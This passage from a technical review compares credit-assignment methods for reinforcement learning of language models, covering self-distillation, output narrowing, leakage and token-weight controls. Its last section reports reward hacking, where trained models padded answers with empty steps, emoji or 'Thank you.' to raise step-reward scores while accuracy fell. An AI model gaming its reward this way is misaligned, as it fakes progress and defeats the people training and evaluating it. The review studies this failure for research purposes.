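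The other paper, *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to agents that receive notes about the user from earlier conversations. It classifies each remembered fact by how much the fact should influence the response (not at all, in a limited way or decisively) and by how much it did, and gives each of the nine combinations its own reward. To assign the credit for one combination to tokens, the method removes the facts in that combination from the prompt and measures how the probability of each generated token changes. If the response relied on a fact too much, the penalty goes to tokens that the fact made more likely. If it relied on the fact too little, the penalty goes to tokens that the fact made less likely but that the model wrote anyway.

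In a sample of responses, a human annotator marked the sentences that were key to how the response used the facts. These sentences contained 35% of the tokens and received 62% of the credit. The method therefore finds where a fact's influence appears in the text. As with the commas, this can differ from where the model made the decision that led to that text.

In MemCalib, a coefficient sets how much of the credit the method moves between tokens. At 0, all tokens share a penalty equally, and at 1, a token below the relevance threshold can receive none of it. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Cao and colleagues got the best results at 0.75, which leaves each token at least a quarter of its uniform share. At that setting, the model scored 79.5 out of 100 for using facts appropriately, compared with 72.3 for GDPO and 67.6 for GRPO. Moving all of the credit gave a lower score. Penalties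 that miss the tokens that caused them could explain this, but so could errors in locating the relevant tokens, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

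## What does a model learn from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer?

Token weights determine how much of a response's advantage each token receives. Self-distillation methods usually don't use the advantage. They give the model extra information, such as a correct answer or an error message, have it predict the same response again, and train it to make those predictions without the extra information. The score then affects training only by influencing what extra information the model gets, so the policy that best fits these predictions may not score highest.

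### How the model acts as its own teacher

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SDPO, one of the two founding methods. After the model writes a response, SDPO builds a second prompt from the question and some extra information. This information can be a correct response that the model wrote to the same question, feedback such as a runtime error, or both. The model is called the teacher when it is given the second prompt and the student when it is given the plain one. The teacher doesn't write a response, but assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the student's response. The loss is the KL divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's, summed over all positions.

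The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which the credit for token $v$ after prefix $s_t$ is

$$c_t(v)=\log\frac{q(v\mid s_t)}{\pi(v\mid s_t)},$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. If the extra information raises a token's probability from 20% to 60%, the token's credit is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 25%, the credit is about −0.7. SDPO credits not only the token the model wrote but also the alternatives, in practice the 100 likeliest. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The credits were close to zero except around the tokens that set the end of the range.

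An error message is hindsight information because it depends on what the model wrote, but a correct response sampled separately for the same question does not depend on the tokens being credited. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a teacher whose prompt contained the student's own attempt, which tends to make the teacher favor that attempt. When this teacher wrote new programs, 30% produced the same output as the student's attempt, compared with 10% without the attempt in the prompt. Students trained by this teacher reached 44.5% accuracy instead of 48.3%, and their predictions were less varied.

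The other founding method is on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of work on self-distillation up to August 2026, describes OPSD's teacher as a frozen copy of the model from before training that reads a reference solution from the training data. OPSD also uses the KL divergence in the other direction, of the teacher's predictions from the student's. Many later papers use the name OPSD for any method of this kind.

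SDPO can outperform GRPO. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many responses. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, and SDPO's responses were less than a third as long. The advantage depends on how well the model uses information in its prompt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Part of the gain doesn't come from crediting individual tokens, since SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in a response the average credit for that response.

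### The reward that self-distillation maximises

Hübotter and colleagues describe SDPO as a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Let the reward for each token be the teacher's log-probability for it. The objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log q(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

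which is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher. If the teacher is fixed and its extra information is the same for every response, the best policy is an exact copy of the teacher. The score does not appear in the objective. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's credits are biased if the goal is to maximise the expected score, and compare them to the credits of a critic, which are also biased but less noisy.

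The shaping theorem helps to locate the difference from ordinary training. Suppose the extra information is a reference solution $r$, and the model's predictions with and without it are consistent with each other. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{q(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}=\log P(r\mid s_{t+1})-\log P(r\mid s_t).$$

The credit is a difference of potentials, where the potential of a prefix is the log-probability of the reference solution given that prefix. The potential of a completed response is not zero, so the credit over the whole response sums to $\log P(r\mid y)-\log P(r\mid x)$, which is larger the better the response predicts the reference solution. Two correct responses can have very different totals, and there is no score to outweigh the difference. Fixing the reference solution before the response begins therefore does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

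### How the optimum moves

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, June 2026) works out the optimum when the teacher is given correct responses, called demonstrations. It is the clearest proof that a method of this kind changes the optimal policy.

Their point of comparison is ordinary training with a KL penalty, whose optimum keeps the ratio between two equally correct responses as it was before training. For self-distillation, they assume a teacher frozen at the reference model and a demonstration $d$ drawn at random from some distribution of correct responses. The student minimises

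$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,d))\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)).$$

Define the tilt of a response as the average amount by which a demonstration raises its log-probability:

$$T(y)=\mathbb{E}_d\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The quantity inside the average is called the pointwise conditional mutual information. Writing out both KL divergences and collecting terms turns the objective into

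$$(1+\beta)\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{T(y)}{1+\beta}\Big].$$

Apart from a constant, this is $1+\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a rescaled version of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{T/(1+\beta)}$. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T(y)/(1+\beta)} .$$

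The formula has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum for a score, with the tilt in place of the score and $1+\beta$ in place of $\beta$. If one correct response starts out $k$ times as likely as another, the ratio at the optimum is

$$k\,e^{(T(y_1)-T(y_2))/(1+\beta)} .$$

Suppose $k=3$ and the tilts differ by $\log 2$ in favour of the more likely response. Without a penalty, the ratio becomes 6. With $\beta=1$, it becomes $3\sqrt2$, or about 4.2. Training on the score would leave the ratio at 3.

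Only the KL-regularised optimum shifts in this comparison. A model that answers only correctly maximises the expected score whether it gives one correct answer three times or six times as often as another. But a model that almost always solves a problem the same way gains little from further attempts, and it may fail on a new problem where only the rarer approach works.

Self-distillation can also leave some probability on wrong answers. This can happen in the earlier example, where A and B are correct and C is wrong, if the teacher makes the predictions in the second and third rows of the table.

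| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Teacher after reading A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| Teacher after reading B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Optimum, demonstrations in the model's own proportions | 69.4% | 19.1% | 11.5% | 3.6 |
| Optimum, A and B shown equally often | 58.7% | 29.3% | 12.0% | 2.0 |
| As the fourth row, with OPSD's direction of KL | 65.7% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 2.7 |

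Without a KL penalty, policy gradient training on the score would eliminate C. A student that matches this frozen teacher keeps answering C more than 10% of the time, however long it trains, so the optimum of self-distillation doesn't maximise return in this example either.

As the table also shows, the formula does not always predict less diversity. The gap between A and B widens only if the tilt is larger for the answer that was already likelier. If the demonstrations show A and B equally often, the ratio in the example falls from 2.5 to 2. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the tilt is usually larger for the likelier answer, because a common approach supplies more of the demonstrations and the teacher has the same preferences as the student. This is plausible for language models but is not part of the proof. The direction of the KL divergence also matters. SDPO's direction leads to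 a geometric average of the teacher's predictions, which lowers the probability of any answer that one demonstration makes very unlikely, while OPSD's leads to an ordinary average.

Real training departs from the proof in part because most methods compare the predictions token by token. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the same formula then applies to each next token. The resulting policy can differ from the optimum for whole responses. Suppose that every demonstration makes two openings equally likely, but that the likely continuations of the second opening vary greatly from one demonstration to another. The optimum for whole responses favours the first opening, because no single continuation of the second is likely under all the demonstrations. The token-by-token optimum keeps the openings equally likely. Hübotter and colleagues changed SDPO to account for how each token affects later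 disagreement, but found no measurable gain.

The other departure is that the teacher usually improves along with the student, often as a moving average of the student's weights. Once training settles, such a teacher is the current model plus a demonstration, so matching it no longer keeps the student near the original model, and only the explicit penalty does. If the tilts stay the same as the model changes, $1+\beta$ in the formula becomes $\beta$. The ratio of 3 then grows to 6 at $\beta=1$ and to about 3,000 at $\beta=0.1$, and it grows without limit if there is no penalty.

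### Evidence of narrower answers

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tested the prediction in a simulation with 100 possible actions, divided into four equal blocks. Actions in the first and third blocks earned a reward. For the teacher, they multiplied the student's probabilities by a bell curve centred on a correct action that the student had recently taken. With a KL penalty, GRPO kept both rewarded blocks in use. With self-distillation, the student ended up in whichever rewarded block the starting distribution slightly favoured, at every penalty strength they tried. A strong enough penalty would prevent this by holding the student at its starting distribution. The simulated teacher was designed to favour actions near the correct one, so the simulation shows the effects of that preference but not whether language models have it.

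The second test used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each prompt described a graph in which several chains of named nodes led out from a start node. The nodes in each chain belonged to one concept, such as birds or fruits, and each chain ended in a shape. The model had to find a path to a given shape, which ended two of the chains. In the training graphs, some correct paths had 11 nodes and others had 15, so the model could do well by learning to look for the short ones. All methods used a KL penalty, and the results cover three runs of each.

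Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. On new graphs like those in training, self-distillation did well with a single attempt. On larger graphs, where every path had 20 nodes, its single-attempt accuracy was the highest of all the methods. In both cases, additional attempts helped it much less than they helped GRPO. In a third test, the researchers removed one edge from the chains leading to one of the two targets, so fewer routes worked. Self-distillation solved none of these problems. Its responses also covered the fewest distinct concepts across 64 attempts at the same graph. GRPO's count was also fairly low, but it rose considerably when the researchers added a reward for differing from the other responses in the group.

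More varied demonstrations did not solve the problem. The demonstrations came from models trained with the diversity reward, and the sets were chosen to differ in variety. Whichever set their teacher was given, the students did well on familiar graphs but still used few concepts. In the three-answer example, balanced demonstrations were enough to reverse the effect, so the teacher's own preferences or the course of training must have mattered here.

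The third test used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, over three runs.

| Model and method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 | 22.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 | 6.4 |

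Averaging the loss over three teachers with different demonstrations gave nearly the same results. The pattern held in most subjects. With Olmo on materials science, however, self-distillation was better at both one and sixteen attempts.

The science results are weaker evidence that the model lost approaches than the graph results, because guessing inflates pass@16 on multiple-choice questions. A model that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right in one attempt and a 99% chance of being right at least once in sixteen. A model that becomes more consistent, whether right or wrong, loses some of its pass@16 even if it forgets nothing useful. In the graph task, a lucky guess is much less likely, and the researchers could count the routes directly.

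### Citing a solution that isn't there

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report a different failure in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with OPSD, and its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Throughout the 100 steps they tracked, the model increasingly referred to information it did not have, a problem they call information leakage. In one response it objected to its own calculation because "the reference solution says 'No'", although its prompt contained no reference solution.

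They explain it with a decomposition of OPSD's loss. Let $q_r$ be the teacher's prediction for the next token after reading reference solution $r$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these predictions over the possible reference solutions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_r\,\|\,\pi)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi)+I,\qquad I=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_r\,\|\,\bar q)\big].$$

The second term is the mutual information between the next token and the reference solution. Suppose a problem has two equally common solutions, and the teacher gives a 90% probability to "sine" after reading one of them and to "cosine" after reading the other. The student can't see which solution the teacher read, so it does best by giving each word 50%. Its loss is then 0.37, which is the value of $I$, and training can't reduce it further.

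Because $I$ does not depend on the student, it adds nothing to the expected gradient. Yang and colleagues call the expected gradient benign because it is the gradient for matching the average teacher. They attribute leakage to the deviations of individual updates from this gradient, which pull the student towards "sine" for one example and "cosine" for the next. Early in training, the student is far from the average teacher and the expected gradient dominates. Later, the expected gradient shrinks but the deviations do not. They argue that these deviations accumulate and train the student to guess the reference solution from the question. If they are right, leakage comes from the training process, and the optimum is unchanged.

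However, the explanation does not fit their own example very well. The deviations reflect differences between reference solutions, but a teacher might mention "the reference solution" whichever one it has read. Suppose that at some point in a response, the teacher does this with 5% probability, while the model almost never does it without a reference solution. The average teacher then also mentions it with 5% probability, as does the best possible student, so the expected gradient itself trains the model to cite a solution it can't see. Noise may well cause other kinds of leakage, but this kind would come from a changed target and would persist with unlimited data.

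Yang and colleagues also argue that in self-distillation, a frozen teacher limits how far the student can improve, while one that changes with the student may drift. Hübotter and colleagues' results on programming problems support the second concern more than the first. When the teacher copied the student's weights at every step, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy peaked at 48.8% with a frozen teacher, and at 49.3% and 50.6% with teachers that changed slowly.

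### Trusting the teacher less where it disagrees

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, published in July, keep self-distillation but weaken it where the teacher's predictions differ most from the student's. They reason that a large difference is a sign that the prediction depends on the answer. At each position, the target is proportional to

$$q(v\mid s_t)^{1-\alpha_t}\,\pi(v\mid s_t)^{\alpha_t},$$

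where $\alpha_t$ grows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, up to a maximum. Substituting this target into SDPO's credit multiplies the credit by $1-\alpha_t$, apart from a constant that acts as a baseline.

With a single demonstration and a fixed teacher, this slows learning at some positions but does not change the optimum, because the factor $1-\alpha_t$ stays positive and the expected update is zero only when student and teacher agree. With several demonstrations, the method gives less weight to those that change the predictions most. In the three-answer example, this is the demonstration of B, the rarer correct answer, so the optimum would move further towards A.

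DemoPSD seems to preserve variety in practice. On science questions from the same benchmark that Nicolicioiu and colleagues used, Li and colleagues report that the model's entropy was at least a third higher than with SDPO, and in some cases nearly twice as high, and that its best-of-16 results were better. On GPQA, a separate set of hard science questions, SDPO's accuracy gradually declined during training, while DemoPSD's remained strong. The entropy figures alone would be weak evidence, because Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation had higher token entropy than GRPO on science questions even though its pass@16 was lower. The best-of-16 results are more relevant, though they too come from multiple-choice questions. DemoPSD could produce all of these results by moving the model towards the teacher more slowly, without changing where training would end.

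### Is it enough to fix the sign of each update?

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, RLSD, brings the score back. The score determines whether a token's probability should rise or fall, and the teacher only adjusts by how much:

$$\hat A_t=A\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big],\qquad w_t=\Big(\frac{q(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)} .$$

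Here $A$ is the GRPO advantage, $\lambda$ sets the teacher's influence, and the clipping keeps $w_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Tokens that the teacher favours receive more credit in a successful response and less blame in a failed one. The teacher receives only the correct final answer. The multiplier is always positive, so every token's update keeps the sign of the response's advantage. Yang and colleagues conclude that no information about the answer can enter the direction of the parameter update, and they call RLSD free of leakage.

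The conclusion does not follow. An update sums the contributions of many tokens, so changing the sizes of those contributions can change the update's direction even if every sign stays the same. RLSD's weights also depend on both the token and the outcome, as did the weights that favoured the worse choice in the earlier counterexample.

With an accurate teacher, RLSD would still favour the better of two choices. If scores are 0 or 1 and $q$ is the model's true hindsight distribution given a correct answer, then $q/\pi$ equals $Q/V$, as in GraphHCA, so the better choice gets more credit when it succeeds and less blame when it fails. But a model that reads an answer in its prompt may instead favour the approach that people usually write down.

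Suppose approach C succeeds 54% of the time and the more familiar approach D succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose also that reading the answer triples the model's odds of choosing D over C. Yang and colleagues begin with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, which keeps the multiplier between 0.9 and 1.1. When the model uses the two approaches equally often, the multipliers are as follows.

| Approach | Success rate | Multiplier after success | Multiplier after failure | Average credit |
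|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 54% | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.03 |
| D | 50% | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.03 |

Each credit is the score minus the average score of 0.52, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the weighting stayed this strong, training would end with D from any starting mixture, even though the score determines the sign of every update. If the gap were ten points instead of four, these weights would be too weak to overcome it.

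RLSD avoids this end point mainly because its weighting is temporary. Yang and colleagues reduce $\lambda$ to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps, so the last three quarters of the run are ordinary GRPO. GRPO would move the model back towards C unless C had become too rare to appear in the samples. On average over five tests of reasoning about images, the original model scored 51.5%, OPSD 52.5%, GRPO 53.9% and RLSD 56.2%. RLSD after 200 steps also beat GRPO after 400. This is a remarkably large gain for a multiplier that changes each token's credit by at most 10% and is gone after 50 steps, and Yang and colleagues report no margins of error.

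A later comparison was less favourable. Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, trained smaller models from the same family for 50 steps on geometry problems. They argue that RLSD can't distinguish a decisive token from a routine one that any answer would make more likely. CEPO divides the teacher's probability by that of a second teacher, which is given a wrong final answer from a failed response in the same group. In a successful response, a token gets a large weight only if the correct answer makes it more likely than the wrong answer does. The wrong answer is hindsight information for the failed response it came from, because it shows the second teacher how that response ends.

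The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five tests of reasoning about images.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | OPSD | SDPO | RLSD | CEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 39.7 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 58.4 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 58.5 | 60.6 |

RLSD was slightly behind GRPO with the smaller model and about a point ahead with the larger one, so its advantage in the original paper did not fully carry over. (Heakl and colleagues report an average of 40.1 for RLSD with the smaller model, but the five individual results average 41.0.) They see the low results of OPSD and SDPO as confirmation of leakage. But with the larger model, GRPO also ended below the untrained model, so leakage can't be the only reason for a decline.

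CEPO had the best average at both sizes, but it used five times the learning rate of the other methods. In a run of only 50 steps, that alone could account for much of the difference. CEPO also keeps the sign of each update, and its multiplier can range from 0.75 to 1.25, which is wide enough to favour D even when C succeeds 60% of the time. Like RLSD, it phases out the weighting, here over the first 25 steps. When Heakl and colleagues kept the weighting constant, the best average for the smaller model was 41.4%, barely above GRPO's 41.2%.

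Robert and Qader recommend giving the teacher empty or random information in place of the answer, a control that would help with all these methods. They also ask for tests outside the Qwen family, because even random rewards have raised Qwen models' scores. The comparisons of RLSD and CEPO with GRPO used only Qwen models. The studies of narrowing included Olmo on the science questions but not on the graph task.

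## How can a shifted optimum be told apart from faster or slower learning?

Researchers usually compare ways of assigning credit by measuring accuracy after a few hundred training steps, when the models may still be improving. A method can be ahead at that point and still be heading for a worse policy. Suppose a model has to learn to format its answer correctly and to choose approach C over approach D. A correctly formatted answer scores 1 with C and 0.8 with D, and an incorrectly formatted answer scores 0. The model starts at 50% on both formatting and choosing C. After 300 steps, ordinary training has raised correct formatting to 80% and the choice of C to 60%, for an average score of 0.74. Training with a hindsight split has raised correct formatting to 95% but lowered the choice of C to 30%, for an average score of 0.82. If these trends continue, ordinary training will end at an average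 score of 1 and the hindsight split at 0.8.

Scores also vary with the learning rate, response length and random seed. RED's comparison with attention-based credit, for example, can't distinguish a worse end point from slower learning. A shift may also not show up in benchmark scores. In the experiments on self-distillation and diversity, single-attempt accuracy was often higher than GRPO's even though the answers had become less varied.

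Ordinary training already aims for the highest possible average score on the training problems, so a method that scores higher on them must be learning faster, learning with less noise, or avoiding a poor local solution. On new problems, it may also be generalising better. A higher score is therefore never direct evidence of a shifted optimum, but a method with any of these advantages could still end up at a worse optimum later.

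### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about longer runs, provided that the researchers keep recording the original score.

| Test | Only the speed differs | Same totals, different end point | Changed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train until the score levels off | Same final score | Lower final score from at least some starting policies | Often a lower final score |
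| Start from the best policy | The model stays there | The model may move away | The model may move away |
| Restore the original credit after the score levels off | No lasting gain | The score rises | The score rises |
| Compare the sum of the token rewards with the score | They are equal | They are equal, even as both fall | The sum can rise while the score falls |

Starting training from the best policy is the most efficient of these tests because it doesn't require waiting for convergence. Slow learning can delay a model from reaching the best policy but can't make it leave. In the two-token example where a hindsight split trains the model to write D, a model that starts with a 99% probability of writing C drifts away from it. If training uses a KL penalty, the test has to start from the KL-regularised optimum, because ordinary training would also move the model away from any other policy.

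Restoring the original credit is harder to interpret. The switch is informative only after the score has levelled off, because if the score is still rising, switching to a method that merely learns faster would raise it too. Even then, the score may not recover from a shifted optimum if the better response has become too rare to appear in the samples. RLSD and CEPO both return to ordinary GRPO during training, but after 50 and 25 steps respectively, which is much too early to tell where the weighted updates were leading.

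### Controls that leave the average update alone

A useful control changes the weights without changing the average direction of the update. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) included one. After the model completes a response to a mathematics problem, the paper's method replaces one calculation or sentence at a time with padding tokens and measures how much the probability of the response's final answer falls. Passages whose replacement causes a larger fall get a larger weight, between 0.5 and 4. These counterfactual weights use hindsight because they depend on the final answer the model wrote.

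Khandoga and colleagues compared them with inverted weights, which favour the least important passages, with random weights between 0.5 and 4, and with DAPO's uniform weights of 1. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for 500 steps with three seeds per method. The table gives accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation over seeds.

| Model | Counterfactual | Inverted | Random | Uniform |
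|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 81.9 ± 0.9 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 85.6 ± 0.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 76.4 ± 1.5 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 0.6 |

The random weights show how large a gap can arise when the target is the same. They don't depend on the response and average 2.25 at every token, so they multiply the expected uniform update by 2.25 without changing its direction. Yet with Qwen3-1.7B, random weights finished 0.9 points below uniform weights, and counterfactual weights finished 0.9 points above uniform weights. Noisier updates, larger updates or chance differences between seeds can therefore produce a gap of this size.

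Khandoga and colleagues take the poor results of the inverted weights as confirmation that their measure captures genuine causal structure. The results do suggest that which tokens get more weight matters, but inverted weights could have lowered accuracy by slowing learning or by leading to a worse end point. If counterfactual and uniform weights were approaching the same final accuracy at different speeds, the accuracy gap between them should eventually shrink. The gap had not begun to shrink by step 500, when it was larger than its average over training for all three models. This hints at different final accuracies, but the gap at step 500 was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-3B.

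On programming problems, counterfactual weights led by 1.1 points at step 25 but trailed by 2.9 at step 250 and by 0.3 at step 300. A shifted optimum can produce an early lead followed by a lower score, as in the formatting example. However, Khandoga and colleagues put the noise at 1 to 2 points, and their method searches for arithmetic, so it is poorly suited to code.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, separate two effects of token weights. They train models that answer questions about images, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that measures the change in probability over a whole response. Their method, OVC, gives a token more weight if the model's internal representation at that point is typical of responses with the same sign of advantage. The weights average 1 over a batch of responses but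 not within each response, so OVC can strengthen the update from a whole response as well as shift weight between its tokens. With $g_t$ for the direction that makes token $t$ more likely, and bars for averages over the $T$ tokens of a response,

$$\frac1T\sum_t w_t g_t=\bar w\,\bar g+\frac1T\sum_t (w_t-\bar w)(g_t-\bar g).$$

The term $\bar w\,\bar g$ is the effect of the response's average weight, and the remaining sum is the effect of how the weights are allocated among its tokens. One control gives every token its response's average weight, which removes the allocation effect. Another keeps the same weights but randomly shuffles them among the response's tokens.

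With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, the average score on four benchmarks was 60.4% with uniform weights, 62.7% with OVC, 61.2% with response averages and 59.9% with shuffled weights. Han and colleagues conclude that it matters which token gets which weight. The gap between the two controls, response averages and shuffled weights, gives a measure of the noise. Shuffling gives each position the response's average weight in expectation, so for a given model both controls have the same expected update. They still finished 1.3 points apart, almost as far apart as OVC and response averages. Han and colleagues averaged their main results over four seeds, but the seeds changed only the answers sampled from a trained model. They would have to train each version several times to measure how much training itself varies.

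Han and colleagues note that their weights don't guarantee an unbiased gradient of the expected score. The controls can't show where the biased updates lead in the long run, because the runs lasted only 76 steps.

### Collapses and very short runs

A collapse is easier to interpret than a small gap, because slower learning can't lower a score the model has already reached. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, July 2026) reports several collapses. In the paper, the model recomputes the probability of each token in its finished response, once after a prompt that says the response is correct and once after a prompt that says it is wrong. Of the tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both prompts, more than 91% changed in the same direction. The paper therefore treats a large change as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt, not of importance to the answer. Its method,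 CSCR, reduces the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20%, then rescales the weights to average 1 in each response.

After 300 training steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 53.7% on five mathematics benchmarks with CSCR and 49.0% with GRPO. Giving sensitive tokens up to 20% more weight, the opposite of CSCR's change, also beat GRPO. Opposite changes are unlikely to correct the same error, so part of the gain probably has another source. CSCR's responses also grew to about 11,500 tokens, while GRPO's stayed at or below 10,000. The scores average 32 answers per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs.

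With larger maximum reductions of 50% or 100%, the training reward fell almost to zero. In another experiment, He and colleagues showed the model the correct answer and selected the tokens whose probabilities changed most. For these tokens, they replaced the sign of the GRPO advantage with the sign of the probability change. This reversed the sign for at most about 5% of tokens, but the reward still fell from 0.8 to zero within about 30 updates, and the model filled its responses with repeated words such as "the" and "but".

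These runs moved away from good policies, so slow learning can't explain them. Unstable updates could explain them, because large steps can ruin a model even when the average update points in the right direction. Repeating the runs with a much lower learning rate would help show whether instability is the cause. The experiment with replaced signs already gives good reason to suspect a changed target, because words such as "the" usually received positive credit whether or not the response was correct.

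A run can also be too short to show where training would end up. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) applied self-distillation to KernelBench, a set of problems in writing fast programs for graphics processors. The experiment used a 120-billion-parameter model, five problems and only 320 responses per run. One version of the teacher received execution feedback, such as error messages and running times, and a correct solution if the batch contained one. The control's teacher did not receive the feedback. The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct and faster than the reference program.

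| Teacher | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With execution feedback | 35.6 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 26.3 ± 8.6 |
| Prompt only | 38.8 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 30.4 ± 7.6 |

Feedback did 3 to 5 points worse than the control with every seed. Barnes suggests that feedback is redundant when the score already measures speed so finely. The control itself may have involved very little learning. A teacher with the same weights and prompt as the student makes the same predictions, so every token's credit is zero. The model's success rate before adaptation, 37.5% with seed 42, was close to the control's result for that seed. The experiment is therefore evidence that feedback didn't help at the start of training, but it doesn't show where longer training would lead.

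### Step rewards that change the objective

The clearest cases of a changed target come from rewards for individual reasoning steps. Hindsight is usually not the cause, because a process reward model rates each step using only the text up to and including that step. If the trainer adds these ratings to the score, the total reward changes, and a response can get more reward by including more steps.

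Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented this early on with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Its accuracy on the MATH competition problems was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after PPO with a reward for correct answers. When they added step ratings to the reward, accuracy was 11.2% after the first of five training rounds and then fell further. The model had learned to pad its solutions with empty steps such as "Step ready.", and eventually with single words or emoji. Each empty step had a small positive rating, and in one example the total reached 146. The sum of the rewards rose while accuracy fell, as predicted in the last row of the table.

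Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. Training on the sum of the ratings collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. They replaced the sum with an approximation of the lowest rating in the response, so that adding steps no longer increased the reward. The model then reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on correct answers alone. But around step 270, the reward from the ratings rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you.", which the process reward model rated highly because it had no information about whether anything followed. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems reduced this exploitation and raised the score to 53.3%.

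Later work found similar behaviour in other settings. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which proposes a method called CRM, reports that with two kinds of step-reward model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the text became repetitive. It also reports that rewards tied closely to the final outcome remained robust. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a reward for longer reasoning about charts led to identical, redundant steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques repeated the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

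Models do not always exploit step rewards, and the number of steps can change for other reasons. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for writing at least three lines of reasoning. The trained model wrote about six lines on average. Its correct responses had more lines, and more arithmetic per line, than its incorrect ones, a pattern that simple padding would not produce. *ExpRL* (2026) reports that the number of marked steps fell sharply after training on step rewards, but attributes this mainly to a length penalty.

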